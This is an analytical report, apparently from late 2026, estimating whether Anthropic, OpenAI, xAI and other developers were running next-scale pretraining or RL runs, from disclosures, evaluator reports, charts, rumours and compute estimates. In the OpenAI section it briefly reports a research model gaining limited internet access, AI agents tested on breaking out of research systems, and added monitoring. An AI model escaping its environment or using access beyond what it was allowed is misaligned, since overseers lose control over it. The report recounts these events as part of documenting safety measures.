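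Securities law applies to the company as a whole, not to individual models, so even Anthropic's prospectus doesn't identify a single run.

### What developers report voluntarily

A system card describes a model's abilities, safety tests and known problems. The developer normally publishes it with the model, so it helps outsiders reconstruct past training but gives no warning of the next run. Some developers also publish risk reports between releases, which can discuss models that are only in internal use. These reports can reveal a model earlier than a system card does, but still only after there is a working model to assess.

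The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to embed in their companies could do better. Someone who works inside a developer for months, with access to staff and internal systems, could hardly miss a large pretraining run. They could also check whether a promised delay had happened, which is the kind of verification that Adler, the former OpenAI employee quoted earlier, wanted. But the developer will still want to protect its training plans, and the public will learn about a run only if the terms allow the evaluators to mention it. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers. Those teams could compare a company's notice under Article 52 with how its chips were being used.

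The White House accord that six technology companies signed the same month is a weaker source, because it is a voluntary agreement about internal controls and outside auditors and does not set up a public register of training runs. An auditor checking a company's controls might find a run, but would presumably report it to the company's board.

So far, executives have given the public more direct information about training than any of these channels have. No disclosure law required Altman to mention training at Abilene or Amodei to announce a delay.

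| Instrument | Trigger | Recipient | Public? | Covers training in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice (Article 52) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, reached or expected | European Commission | No | Yes for a new base model, apparently not for RL on an old one |
| EU list of models | Systemic-risk classification | Everyone | Yes, except trade secrets, but apparently not yet published | Possibly |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, under way or planned | Federal government | No | Yes, until its revocation in January 2025 |
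| California SB 53, model reports | Deployment | Everyone | Yes | No |
| California SB 53, risk summaries | Internal use | Office of Emergency Services | No | Not directly |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious safety incident | State government | No | Only if something goes wrong |
| System cards | Release | Everyone | Yes | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The company's own pledge | The evaluators | Depends on the terms | They could see it |
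| White House accord | Voluntary signature | Auditors and company boards | No | Not directly |

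## Is Anthropic training its next-generation model?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay of 30 November 2026 that the company had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", moving the start from November to January. If so, Anthropic was not pretraining its next large model in early December. But Amodei did not say that reinforcement learning (RL) had stopped, and there is good evidence that Anthropic already had models stronger than any it was selling.

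### The delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of the pause. Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It needed the extra weeks mainly to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people want from it). Amodei added that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

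Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay beyond the January date if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. He didn't name the model or say when customers might get it. If pretraining starts in January and takes three to nine months, it will finish between April and October 2027. RL and testing come after that, so a general release before the summer of 2027 seems unlikely.

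Anthropic had mentioned the delay twice before the essay. Its prospectus of 26 October listed the delay among the risks to investors, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. According to the filing, Anthropic had recently decided to delay pretraining a new base model by over a month to make the weights harder to steal. A spokesperson mentioned the delay again on 24 November, in a statement to Mills for the Axios report *Scoop* (2026).

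"Next model" in the essay could have meant whatever Anthropic sells next, but the term in the prospectus, "base model", can only mean a new round of pretraining. The prospectus's filing date also shows that Anthropic made the decision by late October, before the run was due to start, so it did not stop a run already under way.

Even without the delay, the run might have barely begun by early December. Anthropic could have planned to start before 20 November only if the delay is longer than six weeks, because six weeks from any earlier date would end before January.

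In recent months Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment and security, and Rojas reports that it was now moving more than 100 others from the same three areas. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that these transfers are a sacrifice in themselves, and they make a real slowdown more plausible. But Amodei didn't say how many people came from each team. If most came from inference, pretraining may have lost very few.

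Amodei also announced that Anthropic will not use a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable models during its first 14 days. He wants the law to require at least 60 days. The 14-day wait makes little difference to a training schedule that lasts most of a year.

Some news reports confused the pretraining delay with a separate pause in releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a single six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. But the passages he quotes describe two other measures. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its classifiers, which catch misuse, were not good enough for more capable models, and it had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release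 of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from the pretraining delay.

Amodei was describing at least two models, because a company can only hold back a model it has already trained, not one whose pretraining hasn't started. It is unclear whether the models he held back were still unreleased on 30 November, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier and may have been among them.

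### What Anthropic could still be training

Amodei's announcement covers one pretraining run. In a footnote he wrote that Anthropic had not paused its smaller-scale research, which would let it make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Researchers can keep testing ideas on small models and looking for problems that might spoil the big run. Anthropic could also pretrain a new small model, such as a successor to Claude Haiku, its cheapest line, without contradicting the essay or the prospectus.

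RL on existing base models could continue too, and the delay may even have made more chips available for it. Suppose Anthropic had reserved chips equal to 300,000 H100s for the pretraining run and used them for RL during the six weeks instead. At 12.5% utilisation, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for RL, the result would be

300,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.125 × 3.63 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all of Claude Opus 4's training. The 300,000 figure is invented. Anthropic may also have used the chips to serve customers, who wanted more than it could supply in the third quarter. But a six-week gap in pretraining is easily long enough for a very large RL run.

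Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes suggests that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some next-generation models and been about to spend the next few weeks on post-training anyway. The "delay" would then be a normal lull between two pretraining runs. Another commenter replies that using the announcement as cover would be so outrageous that somebody inside would expose it. That is a good argument against an outright lie, but Archimedes' scenario doesn't require one. Anthropic really would have postponed the next pretraining run, and the postponement would have set it back less than readers assumed.

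### The models that Anthropic has not released

Archimedes' suggestion depends on whether Anthropic had a newly pretrained base model that it hadn't released. It certainly had unreleased models of some kind. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for over 150 years, with the help of a "research" Claude that the company had not released.

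The sources are anonymous, and Mills often describes the two companies together, so it is hard to tell how far ahead Anthropic's own models were. The sources also don't say how the models became more powerful. Anthropic could have pretrained a larger base model or done much more RL on an old one. Mills describes RL as one of the techniques behind the rapid progress, which fits the second explanation a little better but doesn't rule out the first.

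A finished model can stay out of public view for months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back Mythos, its most capable line, for four months. Tech Trenches dates this period from February to June 2026. Outside evaluators were testing an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, by March. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, the 5.1 versions in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also updated its other lines, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Haiku 5.5 in October.

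Anthropic has not said publicly which of these models share a base model, so outsiders have to guess from the timing. Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 came out two to three months apart. A large pretraining run usually takes at least three months, and RL and testing come after that, so 5.1 and 5.2 are probably the Mythos 5 base model with more post-training. They could still have new base models, because a company with several clusters can do two pretraining runs at once. The Fable models came out alongside the Mythos ones with matching version numbers, so they may share the base model too. Outsiders can't tell whether Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have their own base models. For the older Opus models, outsiders have only the unconfirmed guess mentioned earlier, that versions 4.0 to 4.8 share one.

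Mythos is the best candidate for a new, larger base model among Anthropic's 2026 releases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress was steady except for a sudden jump at Mythos. A larger base model is an obvious explanation for such a jump, though better methods could also have caused it.

If Anthropic had a finished Mythos in February, it must have completed pretraining by then, probably some weeks earlier. The next pretraining run it has publicly disclosed was due to start in November. Anthropic therefore had at least nine months between the two, with more than a million H100-equivalents available. That was enough time to pretrain another large base model, and the unreleased "research" Claude might be built on such a model. Amodei could still truthfully call the January model the "next"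 one, meaning the next to go into pretraining. But Anthropic may instead have spent 2026 on RL and serving customers, which would also explain the gap, and no public source settles which it did.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at Anthropic's model development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Claude,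 mostly for analysing the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

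Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to these tests less than other companies do. METR also warns that the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate how much the models have improved.

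When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October, it reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that METR had received test scores for unreleased models, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So by late October Anthropic had unreleased models good enough to raise the estimated trend. This is better evidence than Mills's anonymous sources, because METR saw the scores and Anthropic confirmed that it had.

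METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their own work. Outsiders therefore can't treat Anthropic's recent progress as a sign that it had suddenly begun training at a much larger scale. But steady growth in compute would still produce larger runs. At the industry's usual rate of about fivefold a year, the size of the largest run triples in about eight months.

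Infobae also reports that METR saw no sign of major obstacles in methods, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the project and was not confident in this conclusion.

METR's staff may well know whether Anthropic has already pretrained a model larger than Mythos, since they saw data on training compute. The public can't learn this from the report. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers.

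The assessment cannot confirm the pretraining delay either. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, before the planned start date, so it could not have seen whether a run began in November. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since let METR, SecureBio and Accenture embed evaluators in the company with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the developers have not given evaluators the full access this phrase promises, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. By early December, none of the three organisations seemed to have publicly confirmed the delay.

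Anthropic is therefore still the only source for both the original date and the new one. As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside saw the first date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blog still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right. Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a possible cost a month before Amodei publicly presented it as an example of responsible behaviour, and the two accounts agree on the main reason.

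### Where a run in early 2027 could take place

Anthropic has several sites where it could pretrain a much larger model. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of computing power. The last column shows the most computation each site could do in 100 days if all of its chips were used for one run, at 16-bit speeds and 40% utilisation.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Status in early December 2026 | Upper limit for 100 days |
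|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | about 830,000 | Working; Anthropic is probably the main user | 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Google TPUs ordered in October 2025 | about 1 million | Due during 2026; may be spread over several sites | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Colossus 1, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | about 280,000 | Working; Anthropic uses all of it | 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | about 1.11 million | Working; Anthropic's share is not public | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

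The New Carlisle figure is an inference from Epoch AI's finding that Colossus 2 had about a third more computing power. Few of the AMD chips due in the first half of 2027 are likely to be ready in January.

New Carlisle looks like the most natural choice, because Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training partner and the site is already working. The Google chips are just as plausible if enough of them are in one place or Anthropic can link the sites well. The two Colossus sites have drawbacks for this run. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the model's weights, and a competitor, SpaceXAI, owns both buildings. Either company can also end the lease with 90 days' notice, and the run may last longer than that. RL would suit the Colossus sites better, because Anthropic can divide it into smaller pieces and move it elsewhere.

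Whether the January run will count as next-scale depends on how much compute Anthropic used to pretrain its largest released model, presumably Mythos, and it hasn't published that figure. A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could use three times as much. If it had a finished Mythos in February 2026, it probably did most of the pretraining in the second half of 2025. New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. If Anthropic used half of them for 100 days, the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and three times as much would need all of today's New Carlisle for about 55 days. If it used the whole site for those 100 days, a next-scale run would need about 110 days. Both are well within the usual length of a large run.

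Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it trained Mythos at New Carlisle, and a run that used chips at several sites could have been larger. The threshold for a next-scale run would also be higher than calculated if Anthropic had already pretrained and released a bigger model than Mythos under another name, though nothing public suggests that it has. Anthropic's capacity is unlikely to prevent a next-scale pretraining run in early 2027. The need to serve customers is a more serious constraint, since using all of New Carlisle for one run for several months would mean serving them from somewhere else.

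### A judgement for early December 2026

The probabilities here are the author's own and do not come from any source.

Anthropic was very unlikely (about 5%) to be doing a next-scale pretraining run in early December 2026. Statements by Amodei and in the prospectus are specific enough to rule out the run for its "next model", which was postponed. The 5% mostly covers a second large run that Anthropic did not count as its "next model", plus a small chance that the public account is wrong. There is about a 75% chance that the postponed run will start by the end of March 2027. It might not, mainly because Amodei has openly reserved the right to wait longer, and some of Mills's sources inside and outside the companies question whether to train new models at all.

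There was about a 60% chance that Anthropic was doing a next-scale RL run in early December. Anthropic releases new versions so often that it was almost certainly doing some RL, but a next-scale run also has to pass the threefold threshold. RL has been growing faster than other training, the delay may have freed chips for it, and the unreleased models that METR saw must have improved somehow. But Anthropic had just moved RL staff to safety work, and Mythos 5.2 was less than a month old, so a next-scale run had to be a big step up from a very recent one.

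There is also perhaps a one-in-three chance that Anthropic had already finished pretraining a next-scale base model and not released it. If so, the RL in progress in December would probably have been on that model, and Anthropic would have been training its next generation even though the January run hadn't begun.

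## Is OpenAI training its next-generation model?

OpenAI hasn't announced a new pretraining run. Unlike Anthropic, it hasn't announced a delay to its pretraining either. Its clearest statements are about reinforcement learning (RL), which it paused twice in 2026 and restarted both times. The best evidence about pretraining is a single point on a chart from November, for a model that OpenAI did not name. Analysts and anonymous leakers have claimed much more, including two code names and a size, but some of their claims contradict each other.

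### What OpenAI paused and restarted

The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the phrase with the plural "runs", so there may have been more than one. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, told an interviewer the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

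The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to a 23 October OpenAI post, summarised in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. In the same post, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said that "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" restarted that day.

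The October wording doesn't mention pretraining, perhaps because OpenAI had much less reason to pause it. In pretraining, a model only predicts the next piece of text, while in RL it often runs programs and uses tools, so a mistake can affect other people's computers. The August post likewise describes pauses in RL and in inference that could run code or use online tools. The September announcement is less clear. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use", and "with tool-use" could apply to the whole list or only to inference. Pretraining may well have continued through both pauses, although headlines about OpenAI pausing its training suggested otherwise.

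The pauses could still have slowed pretraining indirectly, because OpenAI's researchers use its models to write code and run experiments. OpenAI acknowledged that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The dates also limit which products the large RL run could have contributed to. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart, so that model can't have depended much on anything the run did after 28 August. The run could have contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. After the restart, there were at most 70 days for training and testing before that release, 23 before the September pause and 47 from 1 October. OpenAI hasn't said whether the run finished in time for the release, was still going in December, or ended early.

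OpenAI also hasn't said how large the run was. The largest run on a company's schedule is probably larger than its previous ones, but it isn't necessarily next-scale. OpenAI would also have got less training from the same chips than before. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the inference being monitored, and inference is a large part of RL. If all of a run's compute went to monitored inference, OpenAI would need 120,000 chips to do what 100,000 did before.

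### The unnamed model on the chart

The November chart of log-perplexity is stronger evidence about pretraining. Log-perplexity measures how well OpenAI's base models predict the company's own code, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model, which the paper's version of the chart marks with a hollow square.

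In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes the chart as running from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and "an internal model". thezvi points out a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model. So by 22 November OpenAI had an unreleased base model that predicted code better than the one behind its newest product.

RL on an old base model couldn't have produced this result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes in the company's post that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. A better score requires more or better pretraining. OpenAI might have trained a new base model from scratch or trained an old one on more text.

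But like GPT-5.5's score, this one is weak evidence about the size of the run. thezvi quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks a very large part of recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. The test data is also narrow. If OpenAI had added more code to its training data, the new model would probably have done better on this test without being any larger.

It is also unclear how far along OpenAI was in training this model. Developers measure a model's predictions throughout pretraining, so the score could come from an unfinished run, or equally from a model that had finished pretraining months earlier and was already in RL.

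### Mathematics from an unreleased model

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and attributed them to a model it had not released. It had used the same model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its products in at least one subject, but it doesn't show that the model was larger.

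OpenAI has previously made large gains without a new base model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, the reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini all came from GPT-4o. OpenAI got much better results from that base by using reinforcement learning and letting the models use more compute on each question. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof and use the result as a training signal. OpenAI could also have let an existing model work on each problem for days, which would be too expensive for ordinary customers.

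Still, Pachocki thinks that better pretraining contributed to the breakthroughs. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and the important results began when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's uncertainty about the next token was on average equivalent to a choice between about 2.5 equally likely options, and the newer model's to a choice between about 2.1.

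GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the middle of the year, is a more useful comparison. Microsoft got 0.819 on OpenAI's test with its MAI-2 base model. thezvi reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called that "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The mathematics model therefore seems to have had a clearly better base than GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi doubts that the better score explains the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about these models was improving at the same time.

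Pachocki didn't name the model that scored 0.76, and it may be one that OpenAI has since released. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post from September, claims that Astra had already helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems. The unreleased model behind the October manuscripts could be GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved; an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out six weeks later; or the internal model on the chart. It may therefore have been released by December.

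### A much larger model called Doug

The claim that OpenAI was working on a larger base model comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In one sentence of a note sent to paying clients on 9 July, the firm wrote that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and that "a much larger model code named 'Doug' is actively in the works". *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an article published on 7 August and almost entirely about Google, includes part of that note.

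Kan and colleagues don't explain how they know this or what Doug is larger than. Doug could be larger than GPT-4o, which would be unsurprising, or larger than anything OpenAI had trained. "In the works" could mean that OpenAI was planning the model, pretraining it or already doing RL on it. One reason to believe the note is that SemiAnalysis sells this research to investors and would lose customers if it often made things up.

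The claim about pretraining problems has better support. *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, traces it to November 2025. SemiAnalysis wrote then that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely used new model since GPT-4o, released in May 2024. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had fixed the problem. The July note repeated this.

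According to 华尔街见闻, The Information separately reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff the company had solved key pretraining problems while developing a model called Garlic. The improvements let a smaller model hold knowledge that had previously required a larger one. OpenAI was already using the lessons from Garlic to develop an "even bigger and better model".

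The November chart fits this history well, since its long flat stretch ends at GPT-5.2 and thezvi sees the scores improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards. SemiAnalysis seems to have been right that OpenAI's pretraining stalled and then recovered, which makes its claim about Doug more believable.

华尔街见闻 suggests that the bigger model mentioned in December 2025 was the beginning of Doug, but that is a guess, and Spud is at least as good a candidate. The Decoder relayed the report that Spud had finished pretraining by late March, which would fit a model that OpenAI began developing in December.

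### Bel and the ten trillion parameters

The rumours that followed are more specific and less reliable. Many come from ChrisGPT, an X user who follows OpenAI's unreleased models.

| Date | Source | Doug | Bel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, published 7 August | Kan and colleagues | A "much larger" model, in the works | Not mentioned |
| 9 August | ChrisGPT, reported by 华尔街见闻 | OpenAI's largest pretraining run, separate from GPT-6, due by November | Not mentioned |
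| 31 August | Several leakers, reported by 凤凰网 | Already pretrained, and the base model of GPT-6 Astra | Pretrained with ten trillion parameters, due by the end of the year |

The last row comes from 凤凰网's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成，参数高达10万亿* (2026) and conflicts with ChrisGPT's earlier claim about Doug. ChrisGPT seems to have meant that Doug and GPT-6 were separate models, since he thought GPT-6 was probably Astra and gave Doug its own release date. That makes it hard to reconcile the two claims by treating Doug as the base model for GPT-6.

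OpenAI's claim on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest-ever training run makes the conflict harder to resolve. If Doug was Astra's base model, the claim is consistent with that. If Doug was a separate and larger model, its pretraining can't have been finished by then, and leakers were wrong to report on 31 August that OpenAI had completed both Doug and its successor, Bel. This argument takes OpenAI's claim literally, but the company may only have been comparing Astra with models it had released, or counting chips rather than FLOP.

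凤凰网 also attributes abilities to Bel that a model fresh from pretraining would not have. Bel supposedly beats Astra at programming, works for days without help and coordinates hundreds of other AI agents. Developers train those skills mostly through RL. Either OpenAI was much further along with Bel than the headline suggests, or someone added the abilities to make a better story. 凤凰网 also speculates that GPT-7 might be a "safe snapshot" of Bel from one particular week, and acknowledges at the end of the article that the rumours may be exaggerated.

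Even a correct parameter count would reveal little about the compute. A common rule of thumb is

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

Each weight is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training calculates how to adjust it. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for any one token, so they need much less computation to train and run. The table assumes that Bel has ten trillion weights and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, an invented but reasonable figure. The last column uses the earlier example of 100,000 GB200 chips at 40% utilisation.

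| Weights used per token | Training compute | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | about 350 days |
| 20% | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 70 days |
| 5% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 17 days |

In the first case, OpenAI could not have finished the run by August on the chips that trained Astra, because it had had those chips for only about eight months. In the last case, Bel would have used only 2.3 times the compute estimated for GPT-4.5 and would not count as next-scale even compared with that much older model. We therefore can't infer from ten trillion parameters alone that a model is a large step up in training compute.

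### The "major breakthrough" expected by 2027

On 23 November the Chinese news service 财联社 published a one-line report, which 东方财富网 carried as *OpenAI表示：到2027年可能会出现预训练进展的重大突破* (2026). It translates roughly as "OpenAI says a major breakthrough in pretraining progress may appear by 2027." Readers who had been following the rumours about Doug and Bel could easily take this as a hint about a coming model.

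The source is Pachocki's post for OpenAI, the one with the chart. He was writing about AI systems doing AI research. After seeing a model suddenly solve one old mathematical problem after another, he thought the same could happen in research on pretraining methods. He wrote that "as soon as 2027 we could conceivably see" an avalanche of fundamental advances. The news service made his earliest date sound closer to a deadline and reduced many possible discoveries to one breakthrough. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* also has "by 2027" in its headline, although the article keeps "as soon as".

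Pachocki was warning about this possibility, not promoting a product. He doubts that safety research would speed up enough to keep pace, and he wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. The remark isn't about any model that OpenAI was training in November.

Pachocki also writes in the post that he expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He describes this range as still to come, so the internal model on the chart had probably not reached it. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about four and a half months, and going to 0.68 would take about six. If OpenAI had the 0.76 model by September, it would reach that range in early 2027.

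A large pretraining run usually takes three to nine months, so OpenAI would probably already have to be pretraining such a model in December. This argument is rough because the 2026 trend depends on only a few models, and their dates on the chart are mostly release dates, so OpenAI must have trained them earlier. OpenAI might also hold back because Pachocki himself is asking for limits.

### Which releases could be Doug or Bel

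No public source reliably connects any OpenAI release to either code name. GPT-6 Astra is the best candidate for a new, larger base model. OpenAI credits it to major investment in pretraining as well as RL and alignment. Doug may be that base model, as the leakers claimed in August, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. OpenAI's later announcement compares the next Sol with the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, so that model did come out. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. That is too short for a large pretraining run followed by RL and testing, so GPT-6.2 Astra uses either the same base model as GPT-6 Astra or one that OpenAI started training well before September.

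The price of GPT-6.2 Astra is a weak sign that it isn't much larger than GPT-6 Astra. Larger models usually cost more to run, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a price per token 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI could have cut the price because of more efficient software or competition from Anthropic, which charges the same for Fable 5.2.

If Doug is a separate model and not the base of GPT-6.2 Astra, ChrisGPT's prediction that it would come out by November has failed. His deadline for Bel had not passed in early December, but there was no public sign of a launch. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing models customised for newer markets such as cybersecurity. Such models don't need a new base model.

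The same article gives one reason to think that OpenAI had chips to spare for training. GPT-6.2 sold poorly, and at the end of November the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. If OpenAI had secured enough capacity for the sales it expected, its researchers could be using some of the unused capacity. Weak sales also put pressure on the company to produce a better model soon. OpenAI could also cut its research spending in response, though the Journal doesn't report that it has.

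### How likely was a next-scale run in early December 2026?

These probabilities are the author's own estimates, not figures from a source.

There was about a 55% chance that OpenAI was doing a next-scale pretraining run. The company had not announced any pause in pretraining, its base models were improving quickly, and Abilene had room for about four times as many chips as OpenAI used to train Astra. But OpenAI may have been between large runs, especially if it had just finished the internal model on the chart. It may also have found that better methods were a cheaper way to improve its models than tripling the compute. The rumours about Doug and Bel add only a few percentage points to the estimate, because OpenAI may have used Doug for a model that is already on sale, and nobody has confirmed that Bel exists.

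The chance was higher for RL, at about 65%. OpenAI said that it had planned a very large RL run, restarted it in August and resumed frontier RL in October. The main doubt is whether that run had already ended and become part of GPT-6.2 Astra. If it had, a run in December would need three times as much compute as that one to count as next-scale.

There was also about a 30% chance that OpenAI had already finished pretraining a next-scale base model without releasing it. The internal model on the chart is the obvious candidate. It almost certainly has better pretraining than anything OpenAI was selling, but the company has not published its size or training compute.

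## What is known about Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers?

Google and xAI have said more about their pretraining than OpenAI has. Google announced the start of a large run in July 2026, and Elon Musk often describes xAI's models while the company is still training them. Neither company has published compute figures. There is less evidence about Meta and the Chinese developers, and most of it concerns either buildings or models already on sale.

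### xAI's seven models

On 8 April 2026 Musk said that seven models were in training at Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. The site was too small for several enormous runs at once. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 560,000 H100-equivalents that week. Together, these could do about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit speeds and 40% utilisation.

xAI's best-documented training run, for Grok 3, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a next-scale pretraining run would need at least 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. One run of that size would have used nearly three quarters of the site for 100 days, leaving the other six models to share the rest. At most one of the seven models could therefore have been next-scale, unless xAI trained for much longer or also used other sites.

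The table shows what became of the models Musk has talked about since then, alongside the two largest from April.

| Model | What Musk said | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion parameters ("V9-Medium") | Training finished (May) | Apparently the base of Grok 4.5, which was out by mid-July |
| 2 trillion parameters | Initial training would finish in late July | Released as Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
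| 6 trillion parameters | In training (8 April) | No known link to any release |
| 10 trillion parameters | In training (8 April) | No known link to any release |
| Grok 4.8, size not stated | Pretraining finished, RL under way (10 November) | Limited release planned for that week |
| Grok 5, size not stated | Should beat Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months" (10 November) | Unreleased at the time |

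The first two rows come mostly from IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), and 9to5Mac reported the August release. The 1.5-trillion-parameter model was probably one of the seven on Musk's list, since its training ended only weeks later. It is unclear whether the 2-trillion model was also on it. xAI may have dropped the two largest models, postponed them or renamed one of them Grok 5.

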